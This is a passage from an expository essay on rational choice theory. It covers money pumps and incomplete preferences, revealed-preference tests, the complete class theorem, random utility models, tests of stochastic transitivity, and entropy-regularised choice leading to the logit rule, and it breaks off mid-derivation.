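Thornley replies that an agent can protect itself with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it previously turned down. In the first scheme, an agent that has given up A for B will refuse A−. It has no preference between B and A−, so it loses nothing by its own standards when it refuses. The policy also defeats the longer scheme. After refusing the complete album, the agent won't accept the damaged one, and after refusing the egg and one dollar, it won't accept the egg alone. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to the complete album or to the egg and two dollars, so the agent has no reason to pay.

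Thornley also shows that the policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backwards. Suppose the policy rules out X because X is worse than R, an option the agent refused earlier. Suppose also that this leaves the agent with Y, although it prefers X to Y. By transitivity, the agent also prefers R to Y. Both X and Y are then worse than R, so an agent with foresight would not have refused R.

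This matters for the other axioms too. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so if Thornley is right, only the case against cycles of strict preference still stands. (Gustafsson describes his argument for continuity as only almost a money pump in any case.)

Gustafsson's book predates Thornley's objection but discusses a similar policy, which is to follow a plan as long as one doesn't prefer to abandon it. He agrees that this policy would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he denies that it does. When the agent chooses between B and A−, option A is no longer available, so Gustafsson regards it as a sunk cost and sees no reason why it should affect the choice.

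That objection is serious if the question is what rationality demands. It is weaker as a prediction about machines, because Thornley only needs to show that an agent could follow the policy. A designer could give an agent a list of the options it has refused, and an agent that uses the list will lose less money than one that ignores it.

Another response to Thornley is a short proof that an agent must be somewhat consistent to avoid money pumps. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap, which is negative if the agent would have to be paid to accept. If it would pay 2 cents to swap X for Y and 3 cents to swap Y for Z, then it must demand at least 5 cents to swap Z for X, or else someone could profit by making all three swaps with it. Thornley accepts the proof but points out that it rules out only cyclic preferences. The proof assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every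 swap can compare every pair of options.

Thornley's policy may also seem to complete the agent's preferences implicitly. After trading A for B, the agent will choose B over A−, as if it ranked B at least as high as A. Since it never ends up with something worse than an option it refused, there is always a complete ranking that respects its preferences and puts its final holding above everything it gave up. An observer who sees only the result of one series of trades therefore cannot distinguish the agent from one with complete preferences.

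But no single ranking has to fit the whole series. Suppose the agent starts with the album, swaps it for the egg and one dollar, swaps back, then swaps the album for the egg and two dollars, and swaps back again. The policy allows all four trades, because the agent never takes anything worse than what it has refused. A utility function that fits the first two trades must give the album the same utility as the egg and one dollar, and one that fits the last two must give it the same utility as the egg and two dollars. Yet the agent prefers two dollars to one. Its behaviour is free of waste, but no utility function over eggs, albums and dollars represents it. (A function over whole histories of offers might.)

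### Measuring inconsistency in purchases

Money pumps are mostly thought experiments, but economists can look for the same patterns in shopping records. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another costs no more, the purchase *reveals a preference* for the first. The preference is strict if the other bundle was cheaper, assuming the shopper could have used the change to buy something better than that bundle.

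In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved which lists of purchases fit a utility function. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) gives the modern version of the result. A utility function can account for every purchase if and only if no chain of revealed preferences leads from one bundle to another that is strictly revealed preferred to the first. Economists call this condition the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*. For every bundle, the utility function must also rank some nearby bundle slightly higher. Without this requirement, a function that gives every bundle the same number would fit any data.

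*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives a two-bundle example that violates the axiom. We can call the goods tea and coffee.

| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Shopper buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 tea, 2 coffees | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 teas, 1 coffee | $5 | $4 |

Each week the shopper pays $5 for one bundle when the other costs $4, so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other. A trader could exploit this by selling the shopper the first bundle for $5 in week 1 and buying the second for $4. In week 2 the trader could sell the shopper the second bundle for $5 and buy back the first for $4, ending with the same stock and $2 more.

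Afriat's theorem also gives a test that a computer can run. The purchases fit a utility function exactly when we can find a utility V for each bundle and a positive number λ for each week, roughly the value of an extra dollar that week, that satisfy a set of inequalities. For this shopper they are

V₁ ≤ V₂ − λ₂ and V₂ ≤ V₁ − λ₁.

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

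One careless purchase can make an otherwise consistent shopper fail a yes-or-no test. Afriat therefore proposed an *efficiency index* between 0 and 1. Suppose we count a purchase as revealing a preference only over bundles that cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the value of e below which the inconsistency disappears. Here the shopper spent $5 and the alternative cost $4, so the index is 0.8. These choices could have come from a shopper who pursued a single utility function but wasted up to 20 percent of the budget each week.

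The index can overstate consistency because it depends on the smallest proportional overspend in a cycle. If tea had cost $1.70 and coffee $1.60 in week 2, the shopper's bundle would still have cost $5, but the other bundle would have cost $4.90. The index would rise to 0.98, even though the shopper overspent by a dollar in week 1. The trader's profit would fall only to $1.10. A high index is also weak evidence of consistency if the shopper's budgets barely overlap, because the data then contain few chances to form a cycle.

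Lanier and colleagues measure inconsistency by the trader's largest possible profit. They prove that this profit equals the least the shopper can have overspent across all well-behaved utility functions. It also equals the least utility the shopper can have wasted, if the shopper aims to maximise the utility of the goods minus the money spent on them.

That last aim is more specific than having a utility function. Suppose a shopper buys one packet of tea at $1, then two packets the next week at $2 each because they have just been paid. These purchases form no cycle, as two packets were too expensive in the first week. But a trader could sell the shopper this tea while buying two packets in the first week and one in the second. The trader would lose $1 in the first week and gain $2 in the second, making $1 overall. So a shopper can be consistent in Afriat's sense, with purchases that fit a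 utility function, and still be a money pump in the sense that Lanier and colleagues use.

### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky described as the real argument, comes from statistics. A *decision rule* specifies what an agent does after each possible observation, such as taking an umbrella whenever the forecast is bad. In each state of the world, the rule has an average loss. One rule *dominates* another if its average loss is never higher and is lower in at least one state, and a rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. A rule is *Bayes optimal* if it minimises expected loss under some *prior*, a set of probabilities assigned to the states before any observation.

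Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that, under "some weak conditions", every rule that isn't Bayes optimal has a Bayes optimal alternative whose loss is no higher in any state. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, describe the simplest case, with finitely many states and finite losses. In that case, every admissible rule is Bayes optimal, and every rule that is optimal under a prior giving each state positive probability is admissible.

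A walker with no forecast shows how this works. The losses below are invented.

| Rule | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Optimal when the probability of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 1 | 2 | at least 2/7 |
| Leave the umbrella | 6 | 0 | at most 2/7 |
| Wear a poncho | 4 | 1.5 | never |
| Take a broken umbrella | 7 | 3 | never |

The broken umbrella is worse than the working one in both states. If the probability of rain is q, the broken umbrella's expected loss is 7q + 3(1 − q), and the working umbrella's is q + 2(1 − q). The difference is 1 + 5q, which is positive for every q from 0 to 1, so no belief about the weather can make taking the broken umbrella optimal for this loss function. The same reasoning applies to any rule that is worse than another in every state, because a weighted average of larger numbers is larger whatever the weights.

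The poncho beats the umbrella in dry weather and beats going without in the rain, so neither rule dominates it. But tossing a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella does dominate it, with average losses of 3.5 in the rain and 1 in dry weather. The theorem counts such random rules among the alternatives. Without them, an admissible rule might not be optimal under any prior.

*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains the result geometrically. We can plot each rule as a point, with its loss in the rain on one axis and its loss in dry weather on the other. Because the walker can randomise, the possible points fill a region without dents or holes, and the admissible rules lie on its lower-left edge. We can draw a straight line through any point on that edge without cutting into the region, and the slope of the line gives the prior. Many such lines fit at a corner, which is why any probability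 of rain above 2/7 justifies taking the umbrella. We can therefore infer little about the walker's beliefs from the walker's choice.

The theorem can fail when its conditions are not met. A prior that gives a state zero probability can make even a dominated rule optimal. Suppose a walker leaves a raincoat at home as well as the umbrella, and loses 8 in the rain and 0 in dry weather. Leaving only the umbrella is better in the rain and no worse otherwise, but someone certain of dry weather has no reason to prefer it. With infinitely many options, there may be no best rule. Duanmu and Roy describe a problem in which the agent picks any number above 0 and up to 1, and loses that amount. Whatever it picks, half as much would be better. With infinitely many states, admissible rules may fail to be Bayes optimal, although under some conditions they are limits of rules that are. Brown (1981), in *A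 Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces*, covers most estimation problems with finitely many possible observations, using a procedure that solves a series of modified Bayesian problems.

The theorem cannot show that capable agents will satisfy the axioms, because it assumes much of what is in dispute. As Thornley points out, it starts with an agent that already has complete and transitive preferences, because it assigns a numerical loss to every action in every state. It also judges rules by their average loss within each state, which amounts to assuming expected utility for risks with known probabilities. Someone with the Allais preferences would not accept that assumption. The theorem gives an agent that already accepts it a reason to act as if it had probabilities for the states as well.

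Researchers use the theorem differently in *active inference*, a neuroscience theory that treats perception and action as minimising a single measure of surprise. *What is value* (2012) states that any admissible rule is Bayes optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function, and possibly for more than one. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* leaves out the word "admissible" and takes the theorem to suggest that, for any behaviour, some prior belief makes it optimal. It uses this to explain pathological behaviour as sound inference from a bad prior belief.

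This makes it useful for therapists to ask what belief would make a patient's behaviour sensible. Someone who refuses to use lifts may believe that lifts often fall, and the refusal makes sense given that belief. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a belief exists. Another patient may wash their hands until the skin cracks, which causes pain and raises the risk of infection whether or not the hands were dirty. If the loss function counts only pain and infection, washing less is better either way, so no belief about dirt makes the ritual optimal. The ritual could become optimal if the loss function also counted relief from anxiety, but that changes what the patient wants as well as believes.

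Active inference makes this change easy to miss because it treats preferences as a kind of prior belief. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), for example, describes an agent's preferences as its prior expectations about what it will sense. "Some prior makes this behaviour optimal" can then mean that some combination of beliefs and desires makes it optimal. This claim is trivially true of any behaviour, including taking the broken umbrella, just as we can describe a falling stone as maximising utility. The claim doesn't depend on the complete class theorem.

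## Inconsistency as noise or as shifting tastes

The consistency theorems don't help much with the drinker who takes tea seven times in ten, because no fixed utility function explains the 70/30 split. A second position keeps utility and explains the variation separately. The drinker may have fixed utilities but make random errors, or the drinker's ranking of the drinks may change between occasions, with each choice the best one by the ranking at that moment. Both explanations assume something stable behind the choices, the utilities in the first and the probability of each ranking in the second.

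### Fixed utilities with random errors

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model with errors in 1927. On each occasion, the agent chooses the option with the highest total

U(i) = u(i) + ε(i),

where u(i) is option i's fixed utility and ε(i) is a new random error. Thurstone's errors followed a bell curve. The economist Daniel McFadden, who made such models a standard tool for forecasting choices such as how people travel, used errors with a *Gumbel distribution*, which is similar but has a longer tail on the right. If these errors are independent, choices follow the *logit rule*, under which an option's choice probability is proportional to exp(β × utility). The smaller the errors, the larger β is.

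We can see why by turning the choice into a race. Suppose each drink has an alarm that rings at random moments, tea's seven times an hour on average and coffee's three times. The first alarm to ring is tea's with probability 7/(7 + 3) = 0.7. Now score each drink by minus the logarithm of its waiting time, so that the earliest alarm has the highest score. Each score turns out to equal the logarithm of the alarm's rate plus a Gumbel error. The race is therefore the additive model with utilities log 7 and log 3 and β = 1. (An agent that maximises expected utility plus an entropy term follows the same rule, so logit choices don't prove that an agent makes errors.)

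Errors reverse a choice only when they outweigh the difference in utility, so reversals are most common when the options are nearly equal. With the utilities measured earlier (tea 1, coffee 0.6, water 0.2, nothing 0) and β at about 2.12, the drinker chooses tea over coffee 70 percent of the time, over water 84 percent and over nothing 89 percent. The model's prediction is also sensible when the host adds a biscuit to the coffee. If the biscuit is worth 0.1, coffee's share against tea rises from 30 to 35 percent, whereas a drinker with fixed preferences who was indifferent between the two would now always choose coffee.

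The errors may be the observer's rather than the agent's. Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, point out that observers often can't separate an agent's misperceptions from their own measurement errors. For instance, if an observer doesn't know that the drinker slept badly, the drinker's taste for coffee will seem to vary at random.

### A new ranking for each choice

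In 1960, H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak studied a more general random utility model. In this model, every ranking of the options has a probability. Each time the agent chooses, it draws one ranking at random and takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. Block and Marschak meant the model to describe one person choosing repeatedly. According to Hess and colleagues, McFadden applied it to a population whose members have different tastes and each choose once, and argued that the two versions are formally equivalent. For example, if 70 percent of a café's customers always order tea, the share of tea orders is the same as for one customer who orders tea 70 percent of the time.

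With finitely many options, the additive model can reproduce any mixture of rankings if its errors may be correlated. It is much more restrictive if the errors are independent and identically distributed, as Gumbel errors usually are. The probability of choosing A over B then depends only on u(A) − u(B), and rises as that difference grows. Suppose A is chosen over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Then u(A) − u(B) and u(B) − u(C) are both at least zero, so their sum, u(A) − u(C), is at least as large as either. A must therefore be chosen over C at least as often as the larger of the two rates, a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. The drinker above satisfies it, choosing tea over coffee 70 percent of the time, coffee over water 70 percent of the time and tea over water 84 percent of the time.

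A mixture of rankings can violate this condition. For example, the adviser who picks the nearest meeting place is equally likely to have the ranking ABC, BCA or CAB, so she chooses A over B two times in three, and likewise B over C and C over A. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same mixture among voters in 1785. Independent, identically distributed errors can't produce this pattern, because they would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

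More ordinary preferences can violate strong stochastic transitivity too. Suppose the drinker always prefers tea with a biscuit to plain tea, and prefers plain tea to coffee on 70 percent of days. The condition then requires the drinker to choose tea with a biscuit over coffee every time. But someone who badly wants coffee will choose it even if the tea comes with a biscuit. If the biscuit changes the drinker's choice on only 5 percent of days, the drinker chooses tea with a biscuit over coffee 75 percent of the time. The assumption of independent errors is wrong here, because on days when plain tea appeals less, tea with a biscuit does too.

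In *Moderate Utility*, the economists He and Natenzon (2023) observe that earlier models characterised by their implications for pairs of options impose strong stochastic transitivity and ignore how much the options differ. Their model allows for such differences and overlaps with random utility. Random utility in general doesn't require even weak stochastic transitivity, which says only that majority choices must not form a cycle.

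What it does require is the *triangle inequality*. Consider the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". No ranking makes all three true, since that would be a cycle, and none makes all three false, since that would be a cycle in the other direction. Every ranking makes one or two of them true, so in any mixture of rankings

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

Condorcet's mixture reaches the upper limit exactly. The second adviser from the earlier example, whose choices no mixture of rankings can reproduce, exceeds it.

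| Pattern | A over B | B over C | A over C | Strong stochastic transitivity | Sum in the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, water with Gumbel errors | 70% | 70% | 84% | holds | 1.56 |
| Tea with a biscuit, plain tea, coffee | 100% | 70% | 75% | fails | 1.95 |
| Condorcet's mixture | 67% | 67% | 33% | fails | 2.00 |
| The second adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | fails | 2.10 |

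For up to five options, choice rates between pairs fit some mixture of rankings if and only if every set of three options satisfies the triangle inequality. More than five options require further conditions. With three options the test is easy to pass, because two thirds of all possible combinations of rates satisfy it. Five options give ten sets of three, each with an upper and a lower limit, so the rates must satisfy 20 inequalities.

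### Tversky's cycles reconsidered

This gives us a better way to examine Tversky's 1969 experiment, in which some people's majority choices formed cycles. Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. Each saw all ten pairs of five gambles 20 times and chose one gamble from the pair each time, with other choices in between to make earlier answers harder to remember.

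Majority cycles can arise by chance when choice probabilities are close to one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin for every answer will produce a majority cycle among three options about a quarter of the time, ignoring ties. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found that only one participant's violation of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. In 2005, Jay Myung and colleagues compared several models using a Bayesian method and found support for Tversky's conclusion, but they didn't include mixtures of rankings in the comparison.

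Regenwetter and colleagues tested those mixtures directly. Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice rates outside the limits, but only one was outside by a statistically significant amount. The number of inequalities a participant broke was a poor guide to statistical significance. One participant broke six of the 20 by margins so small that chance could easily explain them (p = 0.34), while another broke only one and had a lower p-value (0.20).

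They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened. The students chose between modern equivalents of Tversky's gambles, a second set of cash gambles with equal average payoffs, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. This gave 54 data sets, three per student. The observed rates satisfied every inequality in 36 of them, and only two violated the model significantly. The test was not especially weak, since it rejected the model 76.6 percent of the time in simulations using choice probabilities that no mixture of rankings could produce.

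Two violations in 54 tests are no more than expected by chance at the 5 percent level. But both came from the same student, in the two sets of cash gambles, with p-values below 0.01. If every student fitted the model and the three sets were independent, the chance that any of the 18 would violate it twice at the 0.01 level would be about one in 200. That student may have had cyclic preferences, even though most of the others show no sign of them. Results from other species are less favourable to the model. In one earlier study that Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed, four of 12 birds violated it significantly.

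Passing the test also doesn't prove that an agent's preferences are transitive. An agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A two thirds of the time, and have all three preferences reversed the rest of the time. It would never have a consistent ranking, but it would choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, exactly as in Condorcet's mixture. Regenwetter and colleagues grant that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit their data, but defend a mixture of transitive ones as the simpler explanation.

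An observer could tell these two agents apart from answers given close together, if their preferences last long enough. Asked about all three pairs on a single day, the adviser would never choose in a circle, while the other agent always would. Regenwetter and colleagues assume instead that people draw a new ranking for every answer. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts this assumption with an analysis in which people have true preferences that may change, and also make errors when they respond.

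Psychologists still disagree about Tversky's result. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that several later attempts to replicate it did not find the same intransitive pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in a predictable way. In their model, which fits most people's choices well, people compare gambles one feature at a time, much as Tversky's employer compared IQ and experience. This finding gives a reason to expect cycles in particular places, which an unrestricted mixture of rankings doesn't. It doesn't refute random utility, though, because Condorcet's mixture also violates weak stochastic transitivity.

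### How noise can produce Allais choices

Errors can also make an agent appear to violate the independence axiom. Tests of the common ratio effect offer a choice between a sure payment A and a gamble B, and another between C and D, which are A and B with the chances of winning scaled down by the same factor. The scaling shrinks the difference in expected utility between the options, so errors reverse the choice more often. Under the logit rule, an agent that chooses A 80 percent of the time has odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A. If the scaling divides both chances by four, its odds in favour of C are the fourth root of 4, or about 1.41 to 1, so it chooses C only 59 percent of the time.

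The same errors can produce the opposite pattern if the agent prefers the gamble. Echenique and Tserenjigmid describe an agent for whom a certain $10 has an expected utility of 8 and a 90 percent chance of $30 has 10.8. Its error for each lottery lies between −1 and 1, which is too small to reverse a difference of 2.8, so the agent always picks the gamble. Dividing both chances by four reduces the difference to 0.7, and the agent then picks the $10 option 21 percent of the time.

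These results depend on adding a separate error to each lottery. In a 2006 model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, the utilities of the outcomes vary instead. On each occasion the agent draws utilities for $10 and $30, then compares the lotteries' expected utilities without error. Scaling down the chances multiplies both expected utilities by the same number, so it doesn't change which lottery the agent prefers on that occasion. Across many occasions, the agent must therefore choose A over B exactly as often as C over D.

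There are good reasons to prefer the shifting-tastes version as an account of noisy expected utility maximisation. Suppose one vending machine delivers tea with probability 0.80 and another with probability 0.79. If the drinker adds an independent Gumbel error to each machine's expected utility, with the same β as before, it will choose the worse machine 49.5 percent of the time. A drinker whose taste for tea varies but who always prefers tea to nothing will never choose the worse machine.

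*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing data on choices between pairs of lotteries reveal little about underlying preferences without strong assumptions about noise. McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked 900 people to value lotteries instead. For example, one could ask which certain sum is as good as an 80 percent chance of $25, and then which sum, paid with a 40 percent chance, is as good as a 32 percent chance of $25. An expected utility maximiser who makes no errors gives the same answer to both questions, while someone with a common ratio preference gives a larger answer to the second. The study found no evidence of a systematic preference of this kind.

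Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that noise can distort valuations too. Suppose an agent's utility for a sum of money is the square root of the amount. The correct answer to both questions is $16, since 0.8 × √25 = √16. Suppose also that an error adds or subtracts one unit of utility, with equal probability, when the agent compares the lotteries. For the certain sum, the agent answers $25 or $9, which average $17. In the second question, the agent receives the sum with probability 0.4, so the sum's utility must change by 1/0.4 = 2.5 to offset the same error. The agent answers $42.25 or $2.25, which average $22.25. Comparing averages would wrongly suggest that this agent violates expected utility.

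Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with the right utility function and errors, an expected utility maximiser can produce any pair of positive averages when the original chance of winning is above one half. Experimenters can instead count how often the second answer exceeds the first. Without a preference for either, this should happen half the time if the errors in the two answers are independent. If the errors are correlated, the share could be anything. McGranaghan and colleagues had already acknowledged the problem with averages and shown that counting is reliable when the errors are jointly symmetric, but that condition restricts how the errors can be correlated.

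Echenique and Tserenjigmid's preferred test, which asks only whether the majority choice flips, gives the right result for both kinds of noisy expected utility maximiser. McGranaghan and colleagues considered another, more permissive standard, which allows people to choose the option they like less up to half the time. Suppose two thirds of people choose A over B but only one third choose C over D. This is consistent with expected utility under the permissive standard, because two thirds might prefer both A and C, always choosing A but choosing C only half the time, while the rest always choose B and D. But allowing so much noise can hide almost any violation. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated people who follow *prospect theory*, a rival to expected utility in which people distort the weights they give to probabilities. The permissive standard detected a violation in 3 of 10,000 simulations,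 and the majority test detected a violation in 9,727 of them.

The results also depend on which lotteries are used. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tested 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities on a simulated agent that follows prospect theory and makes no errors. Only 10.5 percent of them produced a common ratio effect, so the 10 percent found in McGranaghan and colleagues' data doesn't show that people obey the axiom. But the reverse effect was equally common in those data, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to overvalue certainty. A later paper, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), examines a wider range of lotteries, finds regularities that don't fit the leading alternatives to expected utility, and proposes a new model based on "upside potential". The dispute is therefore more about which violations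 people's preferences contain than about whether noise explains them all.

### Observations that would refute random utility

Choices that violate strong stochastic transitivity rule out independent, identically distributed errors, but other random utility models may still fit. Independent, identically distributed Gumbel errors also imply *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), meaning that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities doesn't depend on which other options are available. To refute random utility altogether, an observer needs choice probabilities that no mixture of rankings can produce, such as ones that clearly violate the triangle inequality.

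Larger menus provide another test. Under random utility, adding an option can never make an existing option more popular, because any ranking that puts tea above coffee and water also puts it above coffee alone. If the drinker took tea 70 percent of the time from tea and coffee but 75 percent once the host also offered water, no mixture of rankings could explain it. Hess and colleagues note that this condition, called *regularity*, is necessary but not sufficient for random utility. Agents that judge an option by comparing it with the others on the menu can violate regularity, for example by trying to minimise regret over what they turned down.

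*A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for choice probabilities to fit a mixture of consistent agents. It involves a hypothetical bookmaker who sells bets on a consistent agent's choices. Each bet pays $1 if the agent makes the stated choice, and its price in dollars is the probability given for that choice. The condition is that nobody can combine the bets into a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. With the second adviser's probabilities, bets on A over B, B over C and C over A would cost $0.90 + $0.90 + $0.30 = $2.10. A consistent agent can make at most two of these choices, so anyone who buys all three bets loses at least 10 cents.

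Negative probabilities would remove this restriction. We can match the second adviser's choices by giving ABC a probability of 0.7, BCA and CAB 0.2 each, and CBA −0.1. These add up to 1, and the rankings with A above B, for example, are ABC and CAB, which add up to 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. Yang and Brandenburger explain that, with finitely many options, mixtures that allow negative weights can fit any choice probabilities. Random utility is therefore refutable only because it requires every ranking to have a probability of at least zero.

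A refutation also requires that the ranking an agent draws doesn't depend on the menu. Suppose the student always offered the first adviser A or B on Mondays, B or C on Wednesdays, and C or A on Fridays. She would choose A, then B, then C every week, and the sum in the triangle inequality would be 3, even though she always picked the nearest place. Regenwetter and colleagues guarded against this by presenting the pairs in random order and separating them with other choices. An observer who only has records of past choices may not be able to rule out such a link between ranking and menu.

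## How an entropy term spreads probability over choices

An agent that maximises expected utility never needs to vary its choices. Suppose the drinker, for whom tea has utility 1 and coffee 0.6, takes tea with probability p. Expected utility is then p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.4p, which rises with p, so taking tea every time is best. Always choosing the best option is optimal for any menu, because expected utility is a weighted average of the options' utilities, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If two options tie for best, mixing them gives the same expected utility as always choosing one of them.

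Random utility models explain a 70/30 split by letting something change from one cup to the next. In the third position, nothing has to change. The agent picks the choice probabilities themselves, and it maximises

Σ pᵢuᵢ + H(p)/β,

where H(p) is the entropy of those probabilities. A small β gives entropy a lot of weight, and a large β gives it little. With β at 2.12, the drinker's options look like this:

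| Tea/coffee | Expected utility | Entropy term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90/10 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 1.11 |
| 70/30 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 1.17 |
| 50/50 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.13 |

Replacing one tea in 100 with a coffee lowers expected utility by 0.004 but raises the entropy term by about 0.026, so drinking some coffee increases their sum. Beyond 30 percent coffee, each further replacement lowers expected utility by more than it raises the entropy term.

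### Deriving the logit rule

To find the best probabilities for any menu, we need to maximise the total while keeping the sum of the probabilities at one. The standard method adds a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number λ that acts as a price on probability:

L = Σ pᵢuᵢ − (1/β) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + λ(1 − Σ pᵢ).

At the maximum, a small change in any pᵢ leaves L unchanged, so each derivative is zero:

uᵢ − (1/β)(log pᵢ + 1) − λ = 0.

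Solving for the probability gives log pᵢ = βuᵢ − βλ − 1, and therefore

pᵢ = exp(βuᵢ) × exp(−βλ − 1).

The second factor is the same for every option, so it must be whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. This gives the logit rule:

pᵢ = exp(βuᵢ) / Σ exp(βuⱼ).

*rePIRL* (2026), which is about training language models to reason, uses the same short derivation. The derivation doesn't explicitly rule out negative probabilities, but *Beyond Imitation* (2025) explains that it doesn't need to, because the entropy term forces every probability above zero. The benefit of adding a little probability to an option grows without limit as that option's probability approaches zero, so even a terrible option gets some. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* that the solution is also the only maximum, because the objective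 is strictly concave (it curves downwards everywhere).

For the drinker, dividing tea's probability by coffee's and taking logarithms gives

β(u(tea) − u(coffee)) = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The choices determine only the product of β and the utility difference. A utility difference of 0.4 with β at 2.12 fits the 70/30 split, and so does a difference of 0.85 with β at 1.

For three cakes with utilities 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials at β = 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

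| β | Probabilities of the three cakes | Expected utility | Entropy term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.32 | 2.04 | 3.36 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.58 | 0.83 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.002 | 1.95 | 0.07 | 2.02 |

Always taking the best cake would give a total of 2 in every row. At β = 1 the agent gives up 0.42 of expected utility to gain 0.83 from the entropy term. Increasing β raises the agent's expected utility, and Pitis proves that over long sequences of choices, too, a higher β never lowers the expected reward, excluding the entropy term.

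### The value of the best mixture

The condition for a maximum also tells us how large the total can be. Rearranged, it requires uᵢ − (1/β) log pᵢ to be the same for every option. In the β = 1 row, the three values are 2 + 0.41, 1 + 1.41 and 0 + 2.41. The worse a cake is, the more surprising it is to choose it, and the surprise exactly makes up for the lower utility. The total is the average of these three equal numbers, so it must be 2.41 as well. Substituting the logit rule for pᵢ gives a general formula for the best attainable value:

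V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βuᵢ).

This function is called *log-sum-exp*. Akbaş and colleagues show that it is never lower than the utility of the best option and exceeds it by at most (log n)/β for n options. The excess reaches that limit when all the options are equally good and shrinks to zero as β grows.

V rises with each option's utility at a rate equal to the probability of choosing that option. If the second cake's utility rises from 1 to 1.01, V rises by about 0.0025, roughly a quarter of the improvement, because the agent eats that cake about a quarter of the time. The agent will adjust its probabilities slightly, but this barely changes the total because they were already the best available. For an agent that always takes the best cake, improving the second one slightly would add nothing.

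Adding an option always raises V, the agent's objective, even if the option is bad. Suppose the baker adds a cake with utility −1. At β = 1, V rises from 2.41 to 2.44, while the agent's expected utility falls from 1.58 to 1.49.

### Departing from a habit

The entropy term pulls the agent towards a uniform split. Many models pull the agent towards some other *reference distribution* q, such as its habits. They subtract a penalty for departing from q:

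Σ pᵢuᵢ − (1/β) Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The same derivation as before gives

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(βuᵢ) / Σ qⱼ exp(βuⱼ),

and the best attainable value is (1/β) log Σ qᵢ exp(βuᵢ).

Suppose the drinker is used to having coffee four times in five. The odds of tea to coffee are then 1 to 4 from habit alone, and 7 to 3 from utility alone. Multiplying them gives 7 to 12, so the drinker takes tea only 37 percent of the time despite liking it better. An observer who didn't know about the habit would conclude that the drinker prefers coffee. As β approaches zero, the drinker follows the habit, and as β grows, the probability of tea approaches one. An option with zero probability under q is never chosen, however good it is.

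*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) uses this form for agents that start from a prior distribution over their options. *Soft $Q(\lambda)$* (2026) calls the reference a default policy, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Pitis notes that developers also use this form when they train language models on human feedback. The penalty then keeps the trained model close to a reference model.

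If q is uniform, the penalty equals (log n − H(p))/β, so the agent chooses exactly as it would with the entropy term, but the value falls by (log n)/β. For the three cakes at β = 1, the value is 1.31 instead of 2.41, and adding the bad fourth cake now lowers it to 1.05. Mattsson and Weibull's *Probabilistic Choice and Procedurally Bounded Rationality* (2002) also adjusts the value for the number of options, in a model where carrying out a choice takes effort. This adjustment matters only when the agent can choose which menu it will face.

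### Choices made in sequence

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns from rewards that may arrive only after several actions. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in situation s. It consists of the immediate reward r(s, a) plus the expected value of the next situation s′, which the agent multiplies by a discount factor γ if it cares less about later rewards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)].

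An ordinary agent sets V(s′) equal to the highest Q available there. An agent with an entropy term at every step uses log-sum-exp instead:

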